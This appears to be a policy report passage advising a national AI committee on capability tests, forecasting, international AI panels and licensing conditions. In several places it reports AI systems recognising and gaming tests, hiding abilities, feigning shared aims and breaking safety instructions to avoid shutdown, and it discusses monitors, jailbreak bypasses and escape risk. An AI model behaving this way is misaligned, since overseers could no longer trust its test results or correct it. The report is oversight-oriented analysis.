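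Such tests are better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. Suppose 20 novices try a laboratory procedure with a model's help and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate all 20 would fail about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, about 300 novices would have to try and all of them fail. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

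A worse problem, according to the same report, is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Repeating a test doesn't help if the model behaves differently in every run from how it behaves in real use. The committee should ask testers to build exercises from records of real use, check how often the model shows signs of recognising a test, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. It should give less weight to a clean result if the model often recognises tests.

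### AI's share of AI research

If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, every other indicator could start to rise faster. The share of AI research done by AI systems is therefore the best early warning available, but companies hold the data and measure this share in different ways.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) sets out the main figures:

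| Company | Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of 2 to 4 human hours that agents finish without help | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI | The same, for tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that its model Claude leads | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

This table can't be used to compare the companies because they measure different things. OpenAI counts successes among the tasks its researchers chose to delegate, and the researchers may have got better at choosing tasks the agents can do. Anthropic weights tasks by the time they would take a human, and counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings. OpenAI also found that its agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but running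 time doesn't measure how much the agents accomplished.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's researchers still made the important choices, setting priorities and judging which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

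A committee cares most about how using AI in AI research affects the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to an outside estimate. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

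### Clean tests and messy work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that time horizons badly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam compared horizons inferred from test scores with the success of the same models on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the test-based horizons were 33 times longer than those for work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those for work at Google. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents could reliably do research tasks only up to about 12 minutes long.

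OpenAI's own success rates make this plausible. If typical tasks in its two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's curve fits both results when h is about 2.2 hours and k is about 0.66. The agents would then complete about half of the two-hour tasks, but a manager who wants four successes in five would have to keep tasks within the 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

Naam's comparison is open to good objections. Researchers sometimes delegate tasks that nobody could do, so even a perfect agent would fail them. Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, might be further ahead. The test-based figures are also partly extrapolated from a different index. These points could shrink the 33-fold gap considerably, but it would take a lot of impossible tasks to close it.

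METR's newer tests support part of the argument. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design evaluations of AI and its staff judged none of the results useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematics or coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such check for whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

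The committee should choose which number to use according to the danger it is assessing. An attacker trying to break into a network knows at once whether an attempt worked and can try again, so the test-based horizon is a fair guide to hacking. The results from inside companies are better evidence for forecasting when AI could run a research programme by itself.

### How well experts forecast

Experts have mostly underestimated AI's progress on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, predicted scores on several AI tests for mid-2025. Here are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

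| Outcome by mid-2025 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. On the Olympiad question, the specialists' average would score 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95. An uninformed guess of 50% would score 0.25. Four questions about one fast-moving field aren't enough to show that either group forecasts badly in general, but all four errors were in the same direction.

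The institute has since set up a standing panel of more than 300 experts and surveys them repeatedly. In the first round in 2025, they gave an average probability of 23% to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outperforms human software engineers and compresses years of research into days or weeks. They gave 28% to slow progress. It is too early to score these forecasts, but a committee could learn from how they change, since the same people answer each time.

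Even people who know the field well can misjudge how fast AI will progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Within weeks the measured time horizon had risen from 5 hours to 12, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

Forecasts of real work may be wrong in the other direction. *AI 2027*, an influential scenario published in 2025, implied horizons more than 110 times as long as those Naam calculated for OpenAI and Google. The committee should forecast test results and real work separately, attach probabilities to both, and publish scores for its forecasts when the results come in. If three forecasts in a row had underestimated progress, the committee would have a reason to adjust the next one.

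### Reports by date or by threshold

If a measure doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) between annual reports. METR's long-run estimate for the time horizon is a doubling every seven months, and Newsroom America gives four. The difference matters a great deal:

| Time between reports | Growth if d = 7 | Growth if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
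| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 10.8 times | 64 times |

The Pentagon committee's only required report is due about thirteen and a half months after the act that created the committee. In that time, the horizon would grow almost fourfold at the slower rate and tenfold at the faster one.

A law could instead require a report whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, which would remove the delay of waiting for the next annual report. Suppose the best horizon in the last annual report was 4 hours and the law sets the review threshold at 16 hours, two doublings away. If the doubling time d is 4 months, a model reaches the threshold after eight months, and the next annual report comes four months later, when the horizon has doubled again to 32 hours. If d is 7 months, a model reaches the threshold two months after the next annual report, and the committee wouldn't formally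 report it for another ten months.

The trigger also depends on somebody testing each new model promptly. METR needs at least one or two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, doesn't cover every release, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. A law containing such a trigger would also need to require testing.

Measurement error makes the choice of threshold harder. The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that the error could easily be a doubling in either direction. If one doubling is the standard error, these are the chances that a single measurement sets off the alarm:

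| True horizon | Alarm set at 16 hours | Alarm set at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 16% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 84% |
| 32 hours | 84% | 98% |

With the alarm at 16 hours, the committee misses half of the models that have just reached the danger point. Lowering it to 8 hours cuts that share to 16%, but half of the models with a true horizon of 8 hours then cause a false alarm. The right setting depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a missed crossing does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary review, the committee should hold a review whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%.

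A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a second test and a meeting, but a lot if it stops a release. The law could therefore set a low threshold for further testing and require stronger evidence before the committee recommends restrictions. Too many alarms would still do damage, because ministers would learn to ignore them.

Anthropic's threshold shows what can go wrong when the developer decides whether it has been reached. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that automation plausibly be the cause. In August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version of the same document, the company admitted the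 speedup might already exceed a factor of 2. It also reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

By November Cotra thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, while the company had said only that it might do so very soon. The interval around METR's main estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is too small to matter. A rough reading of that interval gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2, far more than the 5% that would justify a review in the example above. A statutory trigger should therefore specify who makes the calculation, and should depend on the probability that the threshold has been crossed instead of the central estimate.

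Triggers can't fully replace scheduled reports, because a trigger may never go off if its test is saturated or a model hides its abilities. A committee that relied only on triggers could stay silent for years and appear to have nothing to report. A report every six months would prevent that, especially if the committee had to confirm each time that every test behind a trigger could still detect a model crossing the threshold.

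## International scientific panels on AI

A national committee knows little about the work of foreign laboratories, and other countries have little reason to trust its conclusions. An international panel can help with both problems by bringing together scientists from rival countries and giving governments without large AI companies or testing institutes an assessment they helped to commission. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

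An international panel can't do the rest of a national committee's job. It has no applications to advise on, because no world regulator grants authorisations. It also has no right to demand evidence from developers, and governments are unlikely to show it their intelligence files. Its members therefore work mostly from published research. The two main examples, the UN panel and the group that writes the *International AI Safety Report*, both avoid telling governments what to do.

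### How the UN set up its panel

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI on 26 August 2025 by adopting Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them. The list must balance regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

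The cap on nationality stops any country from dominating the panel, but it also limits the number of members from the countries that build the leading models. Two members are American and two are Chinese, together a tenth of the total. By the panel's figures, institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025.

Nationality is only a rough guide to experience, since scientists often work abroad. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies (*The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, both as candidates and throughout their term, but doesn't bar them from having any. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, excludes anyone who works for an AI provider. Ahmed reported in September 2026 that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed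 the companies it assessed (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*).

The resolution provides no new budget, so the UN must support the panel from existing resources and voluntary contributions, which it makes public. In the first report, the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, without whom it says it couldn't have done its work. A panel that depends on a few donors could lose much of its support if one of them disliked a report.

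The panel synthesises existing research and does not run its own tests. Its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. It is also not allowed to cover military AI, so it can't tell governments whether a rival is building AGI for its armed forces, which is one of the questions Congress gave the Pentagon's committee.

The panel must publish a summary report every year and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that lasts up to two days. It can also issue shorter briefs on single subjects, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments do not have to respond to the reports, briefs or updates. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during the session that starts in September 2027, before the first members' terms end in 2029.

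### What the preliminary report concluded

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to the UN transcript of the launch.

The panel's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's abilities. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel also described how concentrated the industry has become, with the United States holding about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China holding 15%.

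The panel called the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late for it to be useful. Its members acknowledged that they could not say whether productivity gains on single tasks would add up across an economy, or how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found little evidence of how well any of them work.

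The panel mentioned AGI only in passing, in a sentence about how the meaning of "artificial intelligence" has changed, and neither defined it nor estimated when it might arrive. It wrote much more about loss of control. It concluded that this risk grows significantly as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't deal adequately with models that hide their abilities or pretend to share their developers' aims. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

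The report does not give a probability of losing control or name a level of ability at which governments should worry. It places self-improving agents in the "long-term" future without giving dates. At the launch, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who is the other co-chair, said some people in AI companies thought that AI able to design its own successors could be 18 months to two years away. He was agnostic about that forecast but considered it plausible. A national committee could therefore cite the report as evidence that the problem is real, but would need other sources to estimate how soon it might become serious.

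Ressa described the report's contents as "the minimum we all agree on". The members reached what they called a broad consensus, which didn't require anyone to endorse every point. This is a sensible rule for a large panel with little time, but the report does not record who disagreed about what, so readers can't tell a nearly unanimous finding from one that a quarter of the members doubted.

The haste caused some errors. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where they presumably meant "unanimous". The summary compares today's jobs with those of 1945, while a later chapter gives the year as 1940 for evidently the same statistic. Neither error affects a conclusion. Outside reviewers would probably have caught both, but the panel planned its wider consultation with outside experts for after publication.

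### How governments responded

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" in remarks that the UN (2026) published. The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva less than a week later. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, described calls for adaptive rules, technical cooperation, human rights safeguards and a narrower digital divide. Participants also wanted to move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, but Xinhua reported no specific commitment to do so.

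Many governments seem to have cared more about depending on foreign AI than about losing control of AI. Bengio recalled that when the co-chairs met the General Assembly on 19 June, member states asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and national sovereignty. That is understandable, since a country with no frontier developer can't make frontier developers safer but could still lose access to a model its hospitals or banks rely on.

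The American government opposed the panel from early on. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the members, while 117 countries voted in favour. The report's findings on computing power and safety testing mostly concern American companies, so the American government is best placed to act on them.

A more formal response could come in 2027. The resolution asks the co-chairs of the second dialogue to hold talks between governments and agree on priorities for international AI governance. The UN web page "Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*" lists that dialogue for May 2027 in New York, with the panel's next annual report as an input.

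### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is older than the UN panel and deals only with general-purpose AI and its risks, while the panel also covers subjects like farming, schools and minority languages. Britain commissioned the report after hosting the first AI safety summit in November 2023. The interim version, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, came out in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

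Bengio chairs this report too. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Independent specialists write the text, and an advisory panel comments on it. More than 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate the panel's members. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The report makes no policy recommendations.

Bengio and the writers had final say over the text of the International AI Safety Report. The advisers gave technical feedback, but neither they nor their governments could veto any of it. This makes the report quick to finish and hard to weaken. It also lets a government nominate an adviser and later say it never agreed to the findings. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second.

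A year between editions proved too long, so the team published a "key update" in October 2025 on what the newest models could do, and another in November on technical safeguards and risk management. Each was far shorter than the main report and covered only what had changed. For a committee short of staff, this is a better model than a longer annual report, because members can revise just one chapter when the evidence changes.

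### How the IPCC differs

Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) noted that critics and supporters called the UN panel an "IPCC for AI". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate science since 1988. Like the UN panel, it avoids prescribing policy, but it gives governments far more control over its text.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
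|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | Governments nominate advisers, who don't write the text | Scientists on its elected bureaux, mostly from government nominations |
| Governments' part in the text | None | Comments through their nominees | They review drafts and approve the summary line by line |
| Final word | The members, by broad consensus | The chair and the writers | Governments on the summary, scientists on the chapters |
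| Frequency | Yearly, with briefs in between | About yearly, with updates in between | Every six to seven years |

In line-by-line approval, delegates from all the member governments go through the summary together, revising each sentence until nobody objects. The scientists attend and can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. The draft summary discussed in Madrid in 1995 described the human influence on the climate as "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted weaker wording, and after a long argument the delegates settled on "discernible". Although the new word was weaker, oil exporters had now accepted in writing that people were changing the climate.

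Governments sometimes remove useful material. In 2014 they deleted a summary's charts of emissions by country income group, because the charts might have affected negotiations over which countries should cut the most. The information stayed in the full report, which few ministers read.

Unanimity is hard to achieve among many governments. Suppose that 195 governments must approve a sentence, and each independently has a 1% chance of objecting. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 86%. Under a two-thirds rule, it would take 66 objections to block the sentence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that an advisory council seek consensus on the final report but be able to approve it by a two-thirds majority if necessary.

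### Political acceptance and speed

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that no single assessment could satisfy everyone. Including more countries and interest groups wins support but slows the work. Insisting on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but rules out the newest information, which companies hold. Carnegie therefore called for several complementary assessments, and suggested that the UN involve its member states deeply, as the IPCC does.

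The UN's members did not follow that advice. According to Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, those countries wanted a modest way for governments to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments also couldn't agree on detailed working rules, so they left the panel to write its own. As a result, the world has two fast assessments of AI but no slow one that governments have approved.

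Drafting and review take up most of the six or seven years the IPCC needs for an assessment, while the line-by-line approval meeting usually lasts a week or two. For the 2021 volume on physical science, authors had to address more than 78,000 comments. The UN's AI panel saved most of its time by having far less review, and so gave up some quality control as well as some political support.

As an experiment, the panel could keep publishing its report quickly and let governments approve a separate two-page statement of findings. Approval might take a few weeks, and if the talks failed, the scientists' report would still stand. Governments might use those weeks to weaken the statement and then treat the weaker text as the official one. To reduce that risk, the panel should publish its own report first.

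A government that approves a panel's summaries may not keep accepting the science. American delegates approved IPCC summaries for decades, but in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the organisation. Most governments still use the IPCC's findings as the common basis for climate talks, while AI negotiators have no source that is as widely accepted.

### Should the scientists make recommendations?

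At the July launch, Bengio gave the main argument for keeping the panel to science. Policy depends on what people want, and in his view mixing it with evidence distorts the truth. If the panel recommended policies, governments that disliked them would attack the science too. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Forty people who had mostly never worked together agreed on a description of AI within three months, but they would probably have needed much longer to agree on a licensing law.

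At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera pointed out that the US government had withdrawn two advanced Anthropic models and reinstated them only the night before. He asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine models before their release. Both co-chairs replied that making recommendations was not their role. A reporter from AFP objected that the IPCC had spent years explaining the science without getting governments to do enough. Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy, and that scientists can campaign outside the panel, as both co-chairs do.

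That answer is only partly satisfactory, because the dialogue meets for two days a year and can't make binding decisions. Separating science from policy works only if some other body takes up the policy question, as under the ozone treaty, where scientific panels advise governments that regularly vote on binding limits.

The panel also found it hard to stay out of policy. Its report states that legal incentives "are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and describes a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists as a promising option. In a UN press release (2026), Ressa went further and described the risks to societies, security and "our species" as too high. These opinions are reasonable, but they are recommendations or close to it, and the panel did not compare them with alternatives, which it would have done if its job had been to advise on policy.

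A scientific panel can tell governments what a goal would require without recommending the goal, as the IPCC has done well. In 2018, it reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. An AI panel could similarly work out how much access and time testers need for a 95% chance of finding a dangerous hacking ability before release. Governments would still decide whether that chance was worth delaying the release.

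The evidence for such statements is still thin, as the panel found when it looked at governance instruments. Until the evidence improves, an international panel is probably right to confine itself to science. A national committee has less reason to do so, because it advises a government that can act and voters who can remove that government.

### How a national committee could use the reports

A national committee would waste much of its time if it wrote its own general survey of AI every year. It could instead publish a short annex to its report that lists the main international findings and marks each one as accepted, disputed or out of date, with a reason for every disagreement. Members could then spend their meetings on what the international panels can't see: confidential test results, unreleased models, military uses, and the weak points of the country's hospitals, power grids and banks.

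The "out of date" column would fill up quickly. The figures in the UN's preliminary report run to May 2026, and the next annual report is due in May 2027. A committee relying on the preliminary report in April 2027 would be using evidence eleven months old.

The committee should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Bengio chairs both international reports, and the UN panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several of its most important claims, including the evidence dilemma. Both reports also draw on METR's time horizons. The two may agree only because they rely on the same study, so the committee's staff should look up the original study before relying on a claim that appears in both.

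A national committee can best use an international panel's general findings by turning them into questions about particular models. The UN panel reported, for example, that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. The committee should ask the government's testing institute whether the safeguards of each model under review work in every language widely spoken in the country.

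National committees can also influence what the international panels study. The UN panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. Its list of possible subjects for briefs includes the environment, child safety, financial markets and space, but not AGI or loss of control. A committee that wants more on either subject could ask its government to request a brief.

The UN panel only synthesises existing research, so an unpublished test result from a government institute is of little use to it. The institute could offer the panel evidence by publishing a version without the dangerous details, which scientists in 37 countries could then use. When the American testing centre stopped publishing, the panel lost one of the few sources of evidence on American models outside the companies themselves.

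## Advice on the conditions of an authorisation

Unlike an international panel, a national committee might have to advise on particular releases, perhaps several times a month if its government required authorisations. The United States, Britain and the EU don't yet do so for frontier models, but existing proposals and the practice of reactor and drug regulators suggest how an application would run:

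1. The developer applies, naming the model, the uses it wants permission for and the people who will have access.
2. It submits a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for those uses, with evidence for each step. A government institute or an outside evaluator repeats the most important tests.
3. The committee questions the developer and the testers, then sends the regulator its advice and any dissent.
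4. The regulator grants permission, refuses it or asks for more evidence.
5. If it grants permission, it attaches conditions.
6. While the system is in use, the developer reports incidents and repeats some of the tests.
7. If the developer breaks a condition, or new evidence undermines the safety case, the regulator tightens the conditions or suspends or withdraws the permission.

A law could require permission at several points. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider requiring it before training, before a developer publishes a model's weights, and before the developer offers access to the model through its own servers. American reactor builders have traditionally needed two permits, one to build and another to operate. Requiring permission before training is safer, because staff can misuse a finished model, and thieves can steal it, before its release. But the committee would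 then have no model to test, so it would have to rely on forecasts and the developer's security plans.

Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone may have a copy, and the regulator can't recall those copies. The committee should therefore ask for stronger evidence before a release of weights than before a release through the developer's servers.

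The committee can advise at three points in this procedure. It can help write the general criteria, such as what a safety case must contain. It can review single applications. It can also review later changes, when a developer updates a model or an incident casts doubt on a condition. Advice on criteria takes little work and affects every developer, but members who never see a real case won't discover where the criteria fail. Reviewing every case is impractical, though. If six developers each issued a new version every month, a committee that met twice a month would have three versions to review at every meeting.

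### An invented case with three conditions

Suppose a developer applies to sell an AI agent that plans laboratory experiments, orders materials and runs equipment overnight. A customer could use it to make a pathogen more dangerous. The agent could do things nobody asked it to do. And later versions could be more dangerous than the one the regulator approved. The committee advises the regulator to permit the release on these terms:

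| Condition | Test | Trigger for a review |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses to help with a list of dangerous pathogens | Specialists make 600 attempts to get round the refusals, before release and every six months | One successful attempt, or one confirmed case among customers |
| Monitoring software stops the agent when it exceeds its permissions | Each month, testers plant 200 forbidden actions in realistic jobs | The software misses more than 10 |
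| The developer may update the agent without a new application while its dangerous abilities stay close to the authorised version's | Each new version attempts the same 1,000 hazardous tasks, which the developer never sees | 25% more successes than the authorised version |

If all 600 attempts fail, the result supports the claim that fewer than one attempt in 200 works, at least for attackers no cleverer than the testers. If one attempt in 200 could succeed, the chance that all 600 would fail is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or just under 5%. If the testers succeeded once, they would need about 950 attempts in total to support the same claim.

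The monitoring test has to allow for chance. Software that really catches 97% of forbidden actions would fail it about one month in 25, while software that catches only 90% would fail it 99% of the time. The committee could reduce false alarms by allowing more misses, but it would then take longer to notice that a monitor had become slightly worse.

The effect of the update condition depends on which version is used as the baseline. Suppose the authorised version completes 200 of the hazardous tasks and each monthly update completes 6% more than the one before. If the rule compared each version with its predecessor, it would never trigger a review, and within a year the agent would complete about 400. If the rule compared each version with the authorised one, the fourth update would trigger a review, at 252 tasks.

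The conditions should also specify what happens during a review. In this case, the developer would switch off the agent's advanced biology functions immediately after a successful bypass, restrict overnight work if the monitor failed, and keep customers on the last approved version if an update exceeded what the authorisation allowed. The permission would expire after a year, and the developer would then have to show that the agent was still safe enough. This is easier to enforce than requiring the regulator to prove that the agent had become dangerous.

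### A withdrawal without a procedure

In June 2026, a US government order issued without any such procedure led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The company had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards for public use. The Commerce Department used its powers over exports to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the department cited reports that users could override the safeguards and create cybersecurity threats, and it gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

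The government did not publish the order. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. An executive order issued ten days earlier had ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions amount to a de facto licensing regime. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", S&P Global reported.

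A standing committee could have asked whether the bypass worked, how much it helped an attacker who already had other models, and whether the developer could fix it by disabling a few functions. It might also have pointed out that a ban on foreigners would not stop an American criminal from using the same bypass. A committee could not do this work in ninety minutes, but a law could let the regulator act first and require the committee's opinion within, say, five days.

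### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for evaluating advanced AI, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for non-compliance. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket.

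MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from a research institute that wants to prevent superintelligence, explains that the bill would require developers to disclose essentially everything about a system before deploying it, including its data, weights and architecture. The department would test for loss of control, scheming and use as a weapon. Within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. Nationalisation is also an option for managing superintelligence.

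The commentary strongly supports the bill but finds a gap, because developers wouldn't have to disclose anything before training a system or using it internally. After disclosure, the government would know a great deal about a dangerous model, but the decision on whether it was safe enough to release would mostly wait for the later plan.

An expert committee could fill part of that gap by publishing an opinion on each evaluation, stating the conditions it would attach if the department had the power to impose them. After a year, Congress could design a licence from worked cases instead of an abstract plan. The bill has not moved beyond referral to a Senate committee, and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

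### Aguirre's tiered licences

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, goes much further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. An AI that plays chess brilliantly lacks generality, and a chatbot that only answers questions lacks autonomy. He would prohibit systems that combine all three at or above top human levels, at least until scientists know how to control them.

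Systems below that line would need tiered licences, ranging from simply notifying the regulator to giving quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before development starts. Licences would rest on safety cases and independent audits. Developers would report the computing power behind any model above 10²⁵ operations, and governments would cap that computing power at 10²⁷ operations, a limit they could adjust. Aguirre set the cap above the computing power used for any system trained by March 2025. Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would also face strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence.

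Under this plan, a committee could assign systems to tiers, propose changes to the cap, and advise on exceptions, such as a narrow virology model that belongs in a higher tier than its generality suggests. Its hardest job would be judging the guarantees. Aguirre wants each guarantee to consist of a probability and a reason to believe it. Suppose a developer promises that its system will escape control in fewer than one job in a million. To show this by testing alone, the developer would have to run about three million jobs without an escape, and the jobs would have to resemble real ones closely enough that the system couldn't tell the difference. For most such promises, developers would need mathematical proof or a design that makes the failure impossible. A committee might reasonably advise that nobody can yet meet the top tier's requirements, which would make the licence a ban in practice.

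### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which leaked in October 2026, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model's release or use, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The developer could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

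Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, under the draft, the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe.

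The draft is weaker than the company's June policy paper (Anthropic, 2026), which listed several ways to stop unsafe models. In one, an agency would review the evidence and impose remedies directly, with going through a court as an optional safeguard. The paper also discussed licensing evaluators and assigning them to developers at random, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. It proposed that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year.

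Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role on the grounds that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, and that courts already act quickly on urgent dangers at work or from chemicals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him and replies that some AI accidents can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. Both have a point after June's events. Anthropic had just lost its best products to an unpublished order, but a judge new to the subject could need a week to learn what a jailbreak is while a dangerous model stayed online.

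A bill introduced in the House in July would have taken the opposite approach and let the government itself shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Critics prefer the bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Anthropic's draft. The Act relies on independent audits and sets duties according to a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft weaker than the Act, but "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done.

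An expert committee would help Anthropic's scheme most by giving the judge a neutral opinion. The law could require this opinion within 48 hours of a petition, covering whether the danger is real, how soon it could occur, and what effects each possible order would have. The law could also let the judge block the model for those 48 hours. The committee should explain any danger that the legal test doesn't capture well. For example, a model with a 5% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people has an expected death toll of 500, but a court might not call that harm imminent.

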